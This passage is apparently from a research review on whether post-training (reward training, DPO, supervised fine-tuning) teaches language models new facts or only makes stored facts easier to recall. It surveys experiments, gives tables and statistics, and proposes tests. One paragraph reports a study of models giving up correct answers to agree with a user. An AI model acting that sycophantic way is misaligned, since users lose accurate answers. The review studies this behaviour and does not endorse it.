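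A model that learns an outcome from a score may still be unable to state that outcome as a fact. Training that raises its forecast for "Will the proposal pass?" never shows it a sentence saying that the proposal passed. O'Neill and colleagues found that models could often recite a fact from their tuning data without being able to use it. Here the opposite might happen, and the model's forecasts might reflect the result even though it can't answer a direct question about it.

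A model can also get better at dating events because training changes which dates it tends to give. *Time-R1* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for naming the month when news events happened. The training included 7,000 real articles from January to July 2024, after the model's 2023 cutoff, and invented articles for the following seven months. On real news from those seven months, the paper reports that the model predicted dates better than DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 200 times larger. Using invented articles kept the test events out of the training data, but it also gave the model practice at naming months from the test period. The model could therefore have improved partly by learning which months to choose, without knowing anything more about the events.

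## Telling a new fact from one that has become easier to recall

To tell whether a model has learned a new fact or become better at recalling one it already knew, researchers need to know what the model could do before the training. They can sample many answers from the earlier model or examine its internal activity.

### A correctness reward for answers from memory

*Beyond Reasoning* comes closest to testing whether a reward teaches facts. It further trained three small open models, which were already post-trained, by rewarding correct answers to factual questions. The models had to reply with a single name or phrase and no written reasoning, so they couldn't improve by working the answer out step by step. An answer scored 1 if a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged that it matched the known answer, and 0 otherwise.

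The researchers did this separately for four sets of questions, with 2,000 to 10,000 training questions in each. They then removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, including 310 of the 3,610 in Natural Questions. The table shows the percentage of the remaining questions that each model answered correctly before and after the reward training.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
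|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.15 → 46.39 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.42 → 34.12 |
| TriviaQA | 63.54 → 69.89 | 54.86 → 65.85 | 49.39 → 59.94 |
| PopQA | 23.52 → 31.44 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 16.96 → 22.27 |
| SimpleQA | 5.43 → 4.74 | 3.56 → 4.33 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, also improved on Natural Questions, from 34.64% to 49.61%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions helped much less on that benchmark, and slightly lowered Llama's score to 29.45%. But on PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and works, supervised fine-tuning produced most of the gain (29.52% for Llama and 22.07% for Qwen2.5-7B).

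No method improved scores on SimpleQA, a set of very difficult questions. Training on the other question sets didn't help either, so the small number of SimpleQA training questions probably doesn't explain the failure. This failure makes the other gains more convincing, because models that had only learned to phrase their answers to suit the judge should have improved on SimpleQA too. The models probably stored few of the facts SimpleQA tests, so better recall could do little to raise their scores.

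Some of the gain on the other sets may still come from wording. People checked 100 answers from before the training and 100 from after it, and accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8 points. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that produced the scores in the table, accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14 points. It never accepted an answer that people had rejected, but it rejected 11 answers from before the training that people had accepted, and only 5 from after it. The trained models were probably giving clearer answers as well as more correct ones, but the sample is too small for a precise correction.

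Outdated labels could have contributed too, but Natural Questions contains too few of them to explain more than a few of Llama's 16 points.

### What the models could produce before the training

The researchers next looked at test questions that a model had got wrong before the reward training, when it always chose its most probable next token. They had also sampled 128 answers to each question before that training. On Natural Questions, the trained models corrected about 84% of the questions with at least 65 correct samples and about 52% of those with 9 to 16. They also corrected 6% to 13% of the questions with no correct samples.

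They also measured pass@k, which is how often at least one of k sampled answers is right, for up to 256 samples. After the training, one or two samples contained the right answer about as often as 16 or 32 samples had before it. The difference shrank with more samples, and at 256 the earlier models could produce most of the answers that the trained models gave. The paper concludes that the reward made stored facts easier to recall and did not add new ones.

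This conclusion is well supported for the test questions, mainly because the researchers had removed questions about facts that the rewards could have taught. The models received no scores for their answers to the remaining questions, so the training must have improved recall more generally.

The removal was imperfect because two questions counted as the same only if they asked for the same relation of the same subject. The filtering instructions list who wrote *Harry Potter* and who created Hermione Granger as different facts, although a model that learned the second from its rewards could easily answer the first. Pairs like this may account for a few of the corrected answers.

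The starting models had already gone through post-training, so some of the gain may come from restoring recall that they had lost to the instruction tax. The researchers didn't test the original base models, so it is unclear how many of the corrected answers those models would have given.

### What a large number of samples can show

A model can be capable of producing an answer that doesn't appear in 128 samples. An answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample will be missing from all 128 in 28% of cases. The 6% to 13% of questions that the models corrected after giving no correct answer in the earlier samples are therefore not evidence that they learned new facts.

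The models also answered these questions correctly more often than they would have by sampling again from their old probabilities. A correct answer with a probability above about 2% would usually have appeared in the 128 samples, so new samples would rarely have been right more than about 2% of the time. But training on thousands of questions can also teach a model which kinds of answer are common in a test set, so some of the corrections may be better guesses.

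Luck also makes pass@k hard to interpret when *k* is large. If each sample has a probability *p* of containing the right answer, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model knows only that a tune is by one of 100 composers and picks among them at random. The second row of the table shows how often it will name the right composer at least once.

| Equally likely answers | 1 sample | 16 samples | 128 samples | 256 samples |
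|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 56% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 15% | 72% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 12% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 256 samples, this model names the right composer at least once 92% of the time, even though it hasn't stored who wrote the tune. The gap in *Beyond Reasoning* could therefore narrow either because the earlier models stored the facts or because many of their correct answers were guesses. The removal of shared facts is stronger evidence for the paper's conclusion than the pass@k curves. A correct answer is better evidence of a stored fact when there are very many possible answers, as with the name of a new mayor, or when the right name appears much more often than other equally plausible names.

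Sampling can also miss facts that a model stores. *Inside-Out* describes an extreme case in which a model scores perfectly on the paper's internal measure of knowledge for a question, but is highly unlikely to produce the answer even once in repeated sampling. So frequent correct answers before training can show that a fact isn't new, but their absence can't prove that it is, however many samples are taken.

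### The facts in the training questions

If the models learned any facts from the reward, most would be facts from the training questions. *Beyond Reasoning* gives learning curves for these questions. On questions with no correct answer in 128 earlier samples, the average reward started near zero and rose steadily in all three models. The models had therefore begun to correctly answer some questions that they had missed in every earlier sample.

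According to the paper, the models stored these facts but rarely produced them until the right answer turned up during training and the reward made it more common. The algorithm sampled five answers to each question in each of eight passes through the data, or 40 per question. An answer with a probability of 1 in 500 has a 77% chance of being absent from 128 samples and an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 40. About 18% of the training questions had no right answers in the earlier samples, or 1,800 in a set of 10,000. If the right answer to each of these had a probability of 1 in 500, about 140 of them would get at least one right answer to reinforce. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was also very weak (*β* was 0.001), so it would have done little to stop a rewarded answer from becoming common.

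This arithmetic is the same whether the model faintly remembers a name or picks it at random from 500. If it picks at random, it doesn't favor the correct name until that name is rewarded. If training then makes the name its usual answer, the model has learned a fact that pretraining had not taught it. Reward can rise in either case, so the learning curves don't show whether the models learned any of the training facts or whether those facts only became easier to recall.

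A further experiment suggests that better recall explains most of the gain on the test questions. Training only on questions that the models had never answered correctly in the earlier samples produced 83% of the full gain on average. Training on an equal number of questions that they had answered correctly in more than half of the samples produced only 31%. A lucky guess about one composer would not help a model answer unrelated questions, so the difficult questions must have taught it something more general. The same training could also have taught it a few facts about composers, but the test can't show this because it excludes those facts.

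Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite result on Natural Questions. The models quickly reached high accuracy on the training questions, but their test scores barely changed. Training on written answers therefore made the models give those answers, some of which may have been new to them, but did little to improve their recall of others.

None of this training used human preferences. The closest comparison to RLHF is direct preference optimisation on pairs of the correct answer and the model's most frequent wrong answer. Although the correct answer was always the preferred one, this raised scores on Natural Questions by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. RLHF would sample answers during training, as training with the correctness reward did, but labellers sometimes prefer a convincing wrong answer. RLHF would therefore probably help the model recall fewer facts than a reward based on an answer key.

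It is also unclear how far the improvement carries over to other kinds of question. *Beyond Reasoning* reports clear gains when models were trained on one of its question sets and tested on another, except with SimpleQA. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Access*, used a similar method as a baseline, with the same algorithm and a 72-billion-parameter judge. They trained models on multi-step questions, adding some retrieved facts to each prompt, then tested them on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B went from 28.7% to 28.5%, and Qwen3-8B from 30.8% to 32.0%. The set-ups differ too much for this to be a failed replication, but the gain in *Beyond Reasoning* may depend on training with plain questions like those in the test.

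### Recalling an answer in steps

Practice with some facts helps with others, possibly because the model learns to search its memory. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical code, 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A model may fail to name the procedure directly but succeed if it first recalls the chapter of the coding system, then the group of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the single code.

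Zhang and colleagues compared eight models trained to reason at length with ordinary tuned versions of the same or closely related models. On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1%. When they told both models to recall the structure of the codes and consider each option before choosing, V3's score rose to 71.7% and R1's only to 79.2%. The instructions contained no medical facts, so V3 must have got its extra correct answers from what it already stored or by ruling out options. The paired models differ in other parts of their training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

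Searching in steps doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the nearest category shared by two patent codes and scored how well each model recalled the path to it. V3 did better than R1 on the shortest paths (0.865 against 0.725 out of 1), but R1 did better on paths of at least four steps. Each path length had only 20 questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of the training itself in a controlled experiment with Qwen3-8B. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question appear near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of text. They trained the model on 731 questions whose subject and answer never appeared together, as a substitute for facts it had never seen, and tested it on 208 questions whose subject and answer appeared together more than 100 times. Before training, the model had failed every question in both groups three times.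 The training questions were about directors and authors, while the test questions were about composers and capitals.

The model answered 10.1% of the test questions correctly after reward training, compared with 0.96% after supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B, the figures were 7.05% and 0.64%. Since the training contained neither the tested facts nor the tested relations, this is good evidence that reward training can improve access to stored facts.

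The size of the effect is less certain. The 10.1% amounts to 21 questions. A model that answers a question correctly a tenth of the time has a 73% chance of failing three times in a row, so the model may already have been able to answer a few of these, although the low score after supervised fine-tuning suggests that there weren't many. Responses could also be up to 10,000 tokens long, and they earned full reward if an accepted answer appeared anywhere in them. The model could earn more reward by naming several possible answers, and if Zhang and colleagues graded the test in the same way, doing so would raise the test score too.

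The two studies disagree on which part of reward training matters most. Zhang and colleagues tried rejection fine-tuning, in which the model samples answers and then trains on its own correct ones. It reached 9.62% when they sampled new answers for each batch, almost the same as reward training, but 2.40% when they sampled answers only once, at the start. They conclude that the model needs to keep training on its latest answers and that penalising the wrong ones adds little. In *Beyond Reasoning*, repeated rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's score on Natural Questions by 6.6 points and reward training raised it by 16.2, and the paper concludes that learning from wrong answers matters too. The methods also differed. In *Beyond Reasoning*, rejection fine-tuning sampled new answers only after each full pass through the data, and the models couldn't write out intermediate steps, while those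 of Zhang and colleagues could give long responses.

Llama-3-8B improved on news events after tuning that contained no news, and practice in recalling facts step by step could also explain part of that gain. The example answers used in the tuning began by recalling a relevant fact, and a model that learned to do the same might retrieve stored news that it had missed before.

### Comparing the internal activity of base and tuned models

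A different approach is to look for changes inside the network. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They asked the model whether the false statement was true, and replaced one of its internal states with the state from the same place in the network when it had read the true statement. They then measured

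*M* = log [*P*("TRUE") / *P*("FALSE")]

where *P* is the probability of each answer after the replacement. A high value means that the transplanted state carries information that the model uses to judge the statement.

Du and colleagues averaged *M* over all the pairs in a set to map which places in the model matter. The maps for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B were almost identical, with correlations from 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. They conclude that post-training hardly changes where a model stores facts. But the maps mainly show that the subject, the object and the end of the sentence matter, so two models could use the same places and still store different facts.

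Du and colleagues also moved states from one model to the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, while states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. So the base model's representations still work after post-training, but new ones also form. A new representation isn't necessarily a new fact, since the tuned model may encode the location of Paris in an additional form that the base model can't use.

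One of the seven sets came from supervised fine-tuning data, and its maps were just as similar. This set comes closer to testing what tuning adds, but most facts in such data probably also appear in the pretraining text. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a fact that appears only in the tuning data.

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied why models give up correct answers to agree with a user. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. To find the heads that retrieve an answer, they swapped the letters of two options in a multiple-choice question, replaced one head's output with its output on the original question, and measured how far the model returned to its original letter.

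In Llama-3.1-8B, nine of the ten strongest answer-retrieval heads were the same in the base and tuned models. Individual heads' effects correlated at 0.96 between the two models and were almost equal in size. But the ten heads that responded most strongly to a user's opinion in the tuned model had more than twice the effect they had in the base model. This fits the view that tuning changes how a model answers but leaves its knowledge mostly unchanged.

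But these heads only had to select an option already in the prompt, which is easier than recalling a name. Chen and colleagues also used only questions that both the base and tuned models answered correctly before the user gave an opinion, so the comparison excluded any fact that only the tuned model had learned.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found cases in which a base model held the right answer internally but didn't give it. He tested whether six base models and their tuned versions could judge if statements, including negated ones, were true. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity told true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly. Post-training corrected their answers. From the middle layers onwards, the correction was in the model's activity after the statement, where it processes the question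 and prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he traced.

The same training can make answers worse. Laubrock asked models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. On average, the tuned models' answers distinguished the two less well, although classifiers could still use the models' internal activity to tell them apart. In the two models with a published version from every training stage, the change came during supervised fine-tuning. The models judged authorship from text in the prompt, so this result shows how tuning affects their use of information they already have rather than how it affects recall.

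### What these methods can establish about one fact

Suppose a classifier trained on other statements uses only the base model's activations to rate "Paris hosted the latest Summer Olympics" above the same sentence with Tokyo. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the classifier could also be responding to how plausible Paris is as a host. Adding more names makes luck less likely, since the right name has only a 1% chance of coming first among 100 equally plausible ones. But if researchers test 1,000 facts this way, the right name will come first by luck for about ten of them. They can therefore be more confident in an estimate of how many facts in a group the model stores than in a judgment about whether it stores a particular one.

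If the classifier doesn't detect Paris, the model may still store the fact in a form the classifier wasn't trained to detect. When Du and colleagues transplanted states from the tuned model into the base model, the base model often couldn't use them. A classifier trained on the tuned model may likewise fail on the base model, so a difference between the two models' results doesn't by itself mean that tuning added the fact.

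Transplanting a state gives stronger evidence than reading it, because it shows that the model uses the information. Suppose the base model processes the plain question, and transplanting the resulting state into the tuned model makes it answer "Paris". If states from other questions don't have this effect, the base model probably stored the name. But the prompt that produces the state must not contain the answer. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, the true statement named both the city and the country, so the transplant tested whether the model recognised a fact, not whether it could supply one.

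## Tests that would separate the explanations

Groups of facts tell researchers more than single ones, since the explanations predict different gains for facts of different ages.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model's pretraining text ends in late 2023, and researchers sort their questions by how the answers relate to that cutoff. The capital of France is a stable fact. The latest host of the Summer Olympics changed before the cutoff, from Rio to Tokyo. If a state's governor took office in 2025, that answer changed after the cutoff. The question of who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 concerns a new event and had no answer before that day.

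The table shows how tuning should change each group's score if only one explanation were true. The labels are current unless a cell mentions old ones.

| Explanation | Stable facts | Changed before the cutoff | Changed after the cutoff | Wholly new events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning added facts | Little gain | Gain on facts in the tuning data | Gain on facts in the tuning data | Gain on events in the tuning data |
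| Tuning made stored facts accessible | Gain | Gain | No gain | No gain |
| Tuning changed the answer date, or the labels are outdated | No gain | Gain if the answers became newer, and usually a loss with old labels | No gain, but a possible gain with old labels | No gain |
| Tuning led to more or better guesses | Small gain | Small gain | Gain where the new answer is predictable | Gain where few answers are plausible |

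The clearest sign that tuning added facts would be a gain in accuracy on the last two groups that guessing can't explain, measured against current labels. Old labels can produce a false gain on facts that changed after the cutoff. If tuning shifts a model's answers from what was true in 2019 to what was true in 2023, and a fact changed again in 2025, the model will match 2023 labels more often even though its answer to that question is still out of date.

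Researchers can build some of these groups automatically. In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) take dated facts from Wikidata, a public database, and sort them by subject and relation. They keep facts whose answers changed after a model's cutoff, such as Lionel Messi's club, which changed from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and drop those whose answers later changed back. They store both the old and the new answer, and human checkers found 96.7% of the answers to single-step questions correct. But their own prompts include a Wikipedia article with the answer, and a test of memory would have to leave that article out. They also assume that a model knows nothing from after its stated cutoff, and whether that is true is part of what researchers need to find out here.

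In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) wrote questions about facts from before 2024 and about changes between January 2024 and October 2025. They used TruthfulQA for questions whose answers don't depend on time. TruthfulQA would be a poor comparison group for testing RLHF, because GPT-4's score on it rose sharply after RLHF while its exam scores barely moved. It would be better to compare closely matched questions, such as those about governorships that changed hands and those about governorships that didn't.

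Tests of whether a model has learned new facts need a separate control for guessing. In *WORLDREASONER*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) asked six models to forecast events without searching, using questions dated after each model's stated cutoff. The models got 52.7% to 66.7% right. Some of the questions have only two possible answers, such as whether ChatGPT would reach a billion users, so a model can get them right by chance. GPT-5.4 scored 69.2% on all 120 questions and 52.7% on those from after its cutoff. The difference may come from remembered events, though the earlier questions could also have been easier.

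As a control, researchers can add a fifth group of questions about events after the tuned model's release. Neither the base model nor the tuned model can have learned about these events in training, so any gain on them must come from better guesses or a greater willingness to answer. Researchers can then check whether the gain on earlier events is larger than the gain on these.

### Why average gains are not enough

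In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions about stable facts and 100 about new events, which it had never read about. Tuning raises its score from 60% to 70% on the stable facts and from 5% to 17% on the new events, so the gain on new events is 2 points larger. Someone might argue that if tuning had only improved recall in general, the model would not have gained more on the new events.

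The 2 points are well within chance. Treating the four scores as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference between the gains is

2 ± 1.96 · √[(0.6·0.4 + 0.7·0.3 + 0.05·0.95 + 0.17·0.83)/100] ≈ 2 ± 16 points

after converting the square root to percentage points. With 2,500 questions per group, the interval shrinks to about 3 points either way, which still includes zero. It would take around 6,100 questions per group to exclude it.

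Both models answer the same questions, so researchers can estimate the difference between them more precisely by comparing the answers question by question. If tuning never turned a right answer into a wrong one, the margin of error for 100 questions would be about 9 points. Any right answers that became wrong would increase it.

Even with a larger sample, researchers must still choose how to measure the gain. The table compares three measures for the same four scores. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones.

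| Measure of the gain | Stable facts | New events |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in percentage points | 10 | 12 |
| Factor by which the odds rose | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Net share of wrong answers corrected | 25% | 13% |

The gains are nearly equal in percentage points. On the odds scale, the gain on new events is about 2.5 times as large, a difference that would be statistically clear with 2,500 questions per group. But tuning corrected a much smaller share of the wrong answers about new events than in the other group. There is no general reason to prefer one of these measures, so the same data could support opposite conclusions.

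Researchers therefore have to look at the individual questions. Suppose 12 answers about new events changed from wrong to right, none got worse, and the tuning data mentions 20 of the 100 events. If mentions made no difference, two or three of the 12 would be among those 20 by chance. If 11 were, the tuning data would be the likely source. Researchers can also check how often each of the 12 correct answers appeared in the base model's samples before tuning.

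### Scoring the same answers against two dates

The easiest test to run needs no further training. Researchers save both models' answers, score them once against the old labels and once against current ones, and count how many match the old answer, the new answer or neither. If the tuned model's lead is the same with both sets of labels, outdated labels didn't cause it. The test can't show whether the tuned model learned its newer answers during tuning or had already stored them.

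*When Benchmarks Age* ran this test on eight tuned models and five benchmarks. In 70% of the model-benchmark combinations, the model's answers agreed more with current facts than with the benchmark's labels. However, the paper included no base models. Zhao and colleagues did compare Llama 2 before and after tuning, but they designed the tuning to change the date its answers reflected. None of the studies described so far scores a base model and its RLHF version against two sets of labels for all four groups of questions.

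The new labels can also be wrong. If a web search returns an outdated answer, the "current" label will favour whichever model gives older answers. Such errors matter most when the gain is only a few points.

### Comparing checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at different points in training. By comparing checkpoints from after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the reward step, researchers can see when a correct answer first becomes common. They can do this with OLMo 2 because its developers released all the training data, code, checkpoints and logs for its models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the later Olmo 3 family also has several post-trained checkpoints.

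To test whether the base model can already produce a fact, researchers would put several example questions and answers in its prompt to show what kind of reply is expected, then sample hundreds of answers to each question. The examples shouldn't contain the tested facts, and they should be current, because outdated examples could make the model's answers outdated too. Sampling can show that the base model already had a fact, but it can't show that the fact was missing.

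Van Adrichem and colleagues compared OLMo 2 before and after tuning, but they tested 18 facts and used different wording for the two kinds of model. None of the studies described so far follows a large set of recent facts through every stage of ordinary post-training.

Two studies tested their models after each stage of training meant to teach new facts. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, used 128 Japanese news articles from after their model's cutoff. They trained the model on 200 rewordings of each article, then on questions with written answers, and finally with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the same questions, where each preference pair favoured the written answer over the model's own. On samples of 100 questions, accuracy rose from 2% before this training to 14% after the rewordings, 38% after the questions and answers, and 67% after DPO. The final model scored 54% on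 newly written questions.

DPO produced a large gain on recent events. But the model had already seen the same answers during supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may have strengthened the model's knowledge of the facts, made them easier to recall, or both.

In a later study, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tried to separate storing a fact from recalling it. They write the chance of a correct answer as a product:

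*P*(correct) = *P*(stored) · *P*(recalled | stored)

One study used 8,819 cases in which a fact changed, such as a new person taking over a position. It trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on text stating both the old and the new fact with their dates, then applied either ordinary DPO or a modified version. The table shows the model's accuracy after each kind of training.

| Training | New facts | Old facts | All |
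|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.147 | 0.086 |
| Text stating the facts | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.885 |
| Text, then ordinary DPO | 0.620 | 0.855 | 0.738 |
| Text, then modified DPO | 0.987 | 0.976 | 0.982 |

Ordinary DPO did harm because it made the model's own answers less probable, even though about 85% of them were already correct and differed from the written answers only in style. The modified version reverses the pairs in which the model was correct, so that its answer becomes the preferred one, and gives these pairs less weight so that the effects of style cancel out. If a share *p* of the model's answers is wrong, each reversed pair gets a weight of *p*/(1 − *p*).

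Yamamoto and Kawahara conclude that the gain from 0.885 to 0.982 came from better recall. It fits this that ordinary DPO used the same written answers and made the model worse. But in the other 15% of pairs, the model had been wrong and training pushed it towards the correct answer, which could have taught it facts it hadn't stored. Leaving some facts out of the pairs would show how much of the gain remains without them.

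A model may also learn a fact in one training stage but first state it after a later one. For example, it could learn a recent fact from an example answer during supervised fine-tuning but not state it until the reward step makes the model more likely to answer. Comparing checkpoints would then wrongly suggest that the reward step taught the fact.

### Searching the training data

For open models, researchers can search the training data for the fact itself. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a model's training data that match the wording of its answer. The tool searches the complete data for three OLMo models, including the example answers, the preference pairs and the data for the reward step. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the post-training data has 1.7 million documents and 1.6 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the total. Olmo 3 used about 45 billion tokens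 in post-training, according to figures that Vergara-Browne and colleagues collected, so a search there would have to cover far more text.

If a search finds an unpredictable recent fact in the tuning data but not in the pretraining data, the tuning probably added it to the model. If the fact is in the pretraining data, the tuning may have improved the model's recall. If it is in neither, the model may have guessed or inferred it, or the search may have missed it.

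Searches for exact wording miss many relevant documents. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the matching text. Rewording should cause a similar problem with news. A search for "Paris hosted the 2024 Games" won't find a sentence about an opening ceremony on the Seine. It would be safer to search for documents that mention both the subject and the answer, under any of their common names, and then read the matches.

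A match can also be misleading. Text from 2018 may mention Paris as the future host. A fact in a user's question may have no direct effect, because supervised fine-tuning often trains the model only on the answer. Even a fact in an example answer may have little effect if it appears only once. The search also can't find information that reached the model through a reward model's scores. None of the studies described so far searches a model's post-training data to explain a gain on recent facts.

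### Retraining without the recent data

Finding a fact in the tuning data shows that tuning could have taught it. To show that it did, researchers could replace every tuning example that mentions events after the pretraining cutoff with a similar example about older events, then repeat the post-training. If the gain on new events disappears while the gain on stable facts remains, the recent examples caused the gain on new events. Repeating post-training takes far less compute than repeating pretraining because it uses much less text, although sampling answers in the reward step adds to the total.

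But the recent examples also show the model which year to answer for. Removing them could make its answers out of date even on facts that changed before the cutoff, so the researchers would need to check those facts separately. Scores also vary by chance between training runs. In one of Yamamoto and Kawahara's reading tests, the scores of three runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so a 2-point difference between two single runs would be very weak evidence of a real effect.

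A better design would remove a random half of the recent facts from the data, then test the same model on both halves. Its style, willingness to answer and answer date would be the same throughout, so a higher score on the facts that stayed in the data could only come from the data or from chance. Researchers would have to put related facts, such as the results of an election and its primaries, in the same half.

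Some studies have run parts of this test. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned Llama-3-8B with and without recent news, and *Beyond Reasoning* removed shared facts from the test questions instead of the training data. In *PASTA*, Yamamoto and Kawahara also tried supervised fine-tuning alone, without the reworded articles or DPO. That model never scored above 19% on newly written questions in the first five rounds of training, while the full method reached 54% after one round. But leaving out whole stages also reduces the amount of training. None of the studies described so far repeats a general assistant's post-training without the recent data.

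### Planting invented facts

Researchers have the most control when they invent the facts, because the base model can't have read them and the researchers decide where they appear in training.

A full experiment might divide 4,000 invented facts at random into four groups of 1,000. The researchers would put the first group in example answers, the second in preference pairs and the third only in the answer key used for the reward. They would leave out the fourth as a control for guessing. They would need some preference pairs in which a person writes the invented fact into the preferred answer, and others in which the model writes both answers and a labeller who knows the fact chooses between them.

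The facts should also range from easily guessed ones, such as referendum results, to nearly unguessable ones, such as mayors' names. If the arguments about information in the reward are right, the reward alone should teach the model most of the referendum results but almost none of the names. If the model did learn the names this way, those arguments would be incomplete.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have planted the same facts separately in example answers, preference pairs and rewards. O'Neill and colleagues planted invented facts in supervised training, and two other studies come closer to testing rewards.

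In *SE-Bench*, Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave nonsense names to 268 functions in NumPy, a common programming library. For example, the function that computes an average became "kocito". Qwen3-8B solved none of the test problems with the renamed library, even in 64 attempts at each. It solved 39.6% of the problems that needed a single function after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, but none after standard reinforcement learning.

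Yuan and colleagues included the library's documentation in the prompt when the model wrote its solutions and removed it only when they updated the weights, so they weren't testing the reward alone. The samples already contained the right names, so a lack of information can't explain the failure. When they changed the algorithm to resemble supervised fine-tuning, the model solved 51%. The score fell back to zero when they restored either the usual limit on the size of each update or the usual penalty for below-average answers. A different reward algorithm might therefore do better.

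Reinforcement learning did help a model that had already learned the names from supervised fine-tuning, raising its score from 39.6% to 54.4%. In samples of 100 failed solutions, the share of errors that involved invented features of the library's data type fell from 37% to 10%, but invented function names did not become significantly less common. Reinforcement learning had mostly taught the model to use what it already knew better. Someone who compared only the last two checkpoints might have thought it had taught the model more of the library.

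Hou, An and colleagues used real and altered facts. They tested Qwen3-4B partly on Wikipedia-style pages it knew almost nothing about, including pages from after its cutoff. Before this training, the model averaged 4.33% on questions about these pages. With their full method, which adds a written correct answer to the samples, it reached 35.11%. Without that answer, the model scored 1.83% after reward training.

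That low score fits the prediction that a reward can't teach facts the model never produces, but two other things could explain it. The reward training appears to have followed supervised fine-tuning on the same facts, so the model may have lost some of what it had learned. Hou, An and colleagues also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to 5, when 0.01 to 0.1 is typical. The maximum reward for an answer was 2. If the penalty in this comparison was the same and worked as in the standard formula, even the best possible training could raise the probability of a perfect answer, relative to one that earned nothing, by a factor of only about 1.5 (e^0.4).

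Planted facts can also make learning look easier than it is in ordinary tuning, because researchers can repeat them as often as they like. When *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, adding documents kept helping up to about 100 per fact, whereas a real news item may appear in a tuning set once or twice. Nonsense names can make learning look harder, because they are harder for a model to produce than the names of real people. Planting facts shows what each kind of training can teach, but not where a released model learned a particular fact.

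### What outsiders can test on closed models

Outsiders can usually question only the released version of a closed model, so their tests don't show what it could do before tuning. They can still score its answers against old and current labels, add dates to the questions, and sample many answers. They should turn off web search and avoid system prompts that contain recent news.

Outsiders can also look for dates at which a model's knowledge drops, as Pęzik and colleagues did. Their prompt told models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" when they didn't know, so some of the drops may reflect caution. Telling a model to always answer the same questions would reveal more of what it stores, and asking about events after the model's release would show how often it guesses correctly.

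Researchers could use an open model to test whether several drops correspond to different stages of training. In the results of Pęzik and colleagues, the tuned Gemma 3 27B dropped in February 2023 and again in May 2024. Google has published the base version, so researchers could run the same test on it. If the base model dropped in the same months, tuning wouldn't be the cause. If it dropped only in February 2023, even with examples in the prompt and many samples, the later knowledge might come from tuning.

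Comparing successive versions of a closed model is less useful, because the developer may have changed the pretraining data, the tuning data and the refusal policy between them.

To settle the question for a closed model, outsiders would need its developer to disclose the dates of the text used in each training stage, not just one cutoff date. That text includes the curated mix at the end of pretraining, the example answers, the preference pairs and the answer keys. Outsiders would also need to know which other models wrote or graded the data, how recent those models' knowledge was, and whether the closed model could read web pages during the reward step.

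A developer could provide much of the evidence without releasing its data or base model. It could run outsiders' questions on its saved checkpoints, publish the scores for each stage, and search its tuning data for the answers that changed. OpenAI did something similar when it published GPT-4's exam scores from before and after RLHF. Questions about recent events, published with the individual answers as well as the averages, would test much more directly than exam scores whether RLHF teaches new facts.
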